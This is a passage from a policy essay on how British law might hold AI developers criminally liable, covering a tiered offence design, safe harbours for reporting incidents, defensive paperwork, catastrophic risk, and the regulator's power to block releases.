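|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exposing people to a real risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Conduct | Not doing everything reasonably practicable | Management far below what could reasonably be expected |
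| Proof | Regulator proves the risk, and the developer must justify its precautions | Prosecution proves everything beyond reasonable doubt |
| Decision | Regulator, with an appeal to a tribunal | Jury |
| Consequence | Orders to improve, a pause on the release, and penalties based on turnover | Unlimited fine, publicity and remedial orders |

The careless Calder would be guilty of the serious offence. The middling Calder would have to put its trial launch on hold and might pay a penalty, but it would not be treated as a criminal. This leaves companies some room for honest mistakes and keeps criminal convictions rare, so that they still carry weight.

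The drafters should also consider leaving out the senior management requirement. A test of management failure already excludes an engineer's isolated slip, and the Law Commission's original proposal did not include that requirement. Omitting it would make large companies easier to convict, and the 2007 Act seems weakest against them.

Under this design, prosecutors might always choose the easier route. A company that deserved the serious charge could then settle with the regulator and describe the penalty as a technical matter. That would be harder if the regulator had to refer the gravest cases to prosecutors and publish its reasons when it did not.

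### Disclosure, paperwork and catastrophe

Companies may disclose less if prosecutors can use their disclosures to convict them. Anthropic told the public about the eleven-month gap in its filters, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about its agents. Lawyers might have advised silence if either statement could have led to prosecution. NTIA asked whether companies that disclose incidents should have a safe harbour (protection from some liability). RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes safe harbours among six tools that a panel discussed. Australia's rapid review recommended exploring protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses.

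Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape punishment for a terrible decision by being the first to report it. British aviation takes a middle course. Air accident investigators do not assign blame, and police need the High Court's permission to obtain protected material. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, the court gave police the cockpit film but refused them the pilot's statements to the investigators. An AI statute could similarly stop prosecutors from using a company's incident report as evidence while leaving them free to seek the underlying test results. Failing to report would be an offence, so that companies would not be safer staying silent.

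Companies may also respond to liability by writing documents to protect themselves. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may see unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That is good advice, but companies can end up writing documents instead of thinking about the risks. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a lengthy "safety case", meant to prove that the aircraft was safe, had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed that its long service record meant it was safe.

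The lower duty could make this worse, because a developer that has to justify its precautions will keep more records. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking what the developer changed as a result of each test.

Liability deters the largest disasters least. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A developer worth £100 billion loses no more from an accident that causes £10 trillion in damage than from one that causes £100 billion. Its managers may also think that a catastrophe is unlikely while they are in charge, or that no court would be left to try them if one happened.

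Punishing exposure to risk helps because a company can then be fined for a dangerous release even if it harms nobody. But the regulator must still discover the danger, and the likely fine must outweigh the profit. For catastrophic risks, the regulator's access to models before release and its power to block a release are therefore more important than the size of the fine. They matter most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because copies cannot be recalled. Britain could enforce such a power against a laboratory in London, but most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Commons committee acknowledges. A British order might keep a foreign model off the British market without preventing its release elsewhere.
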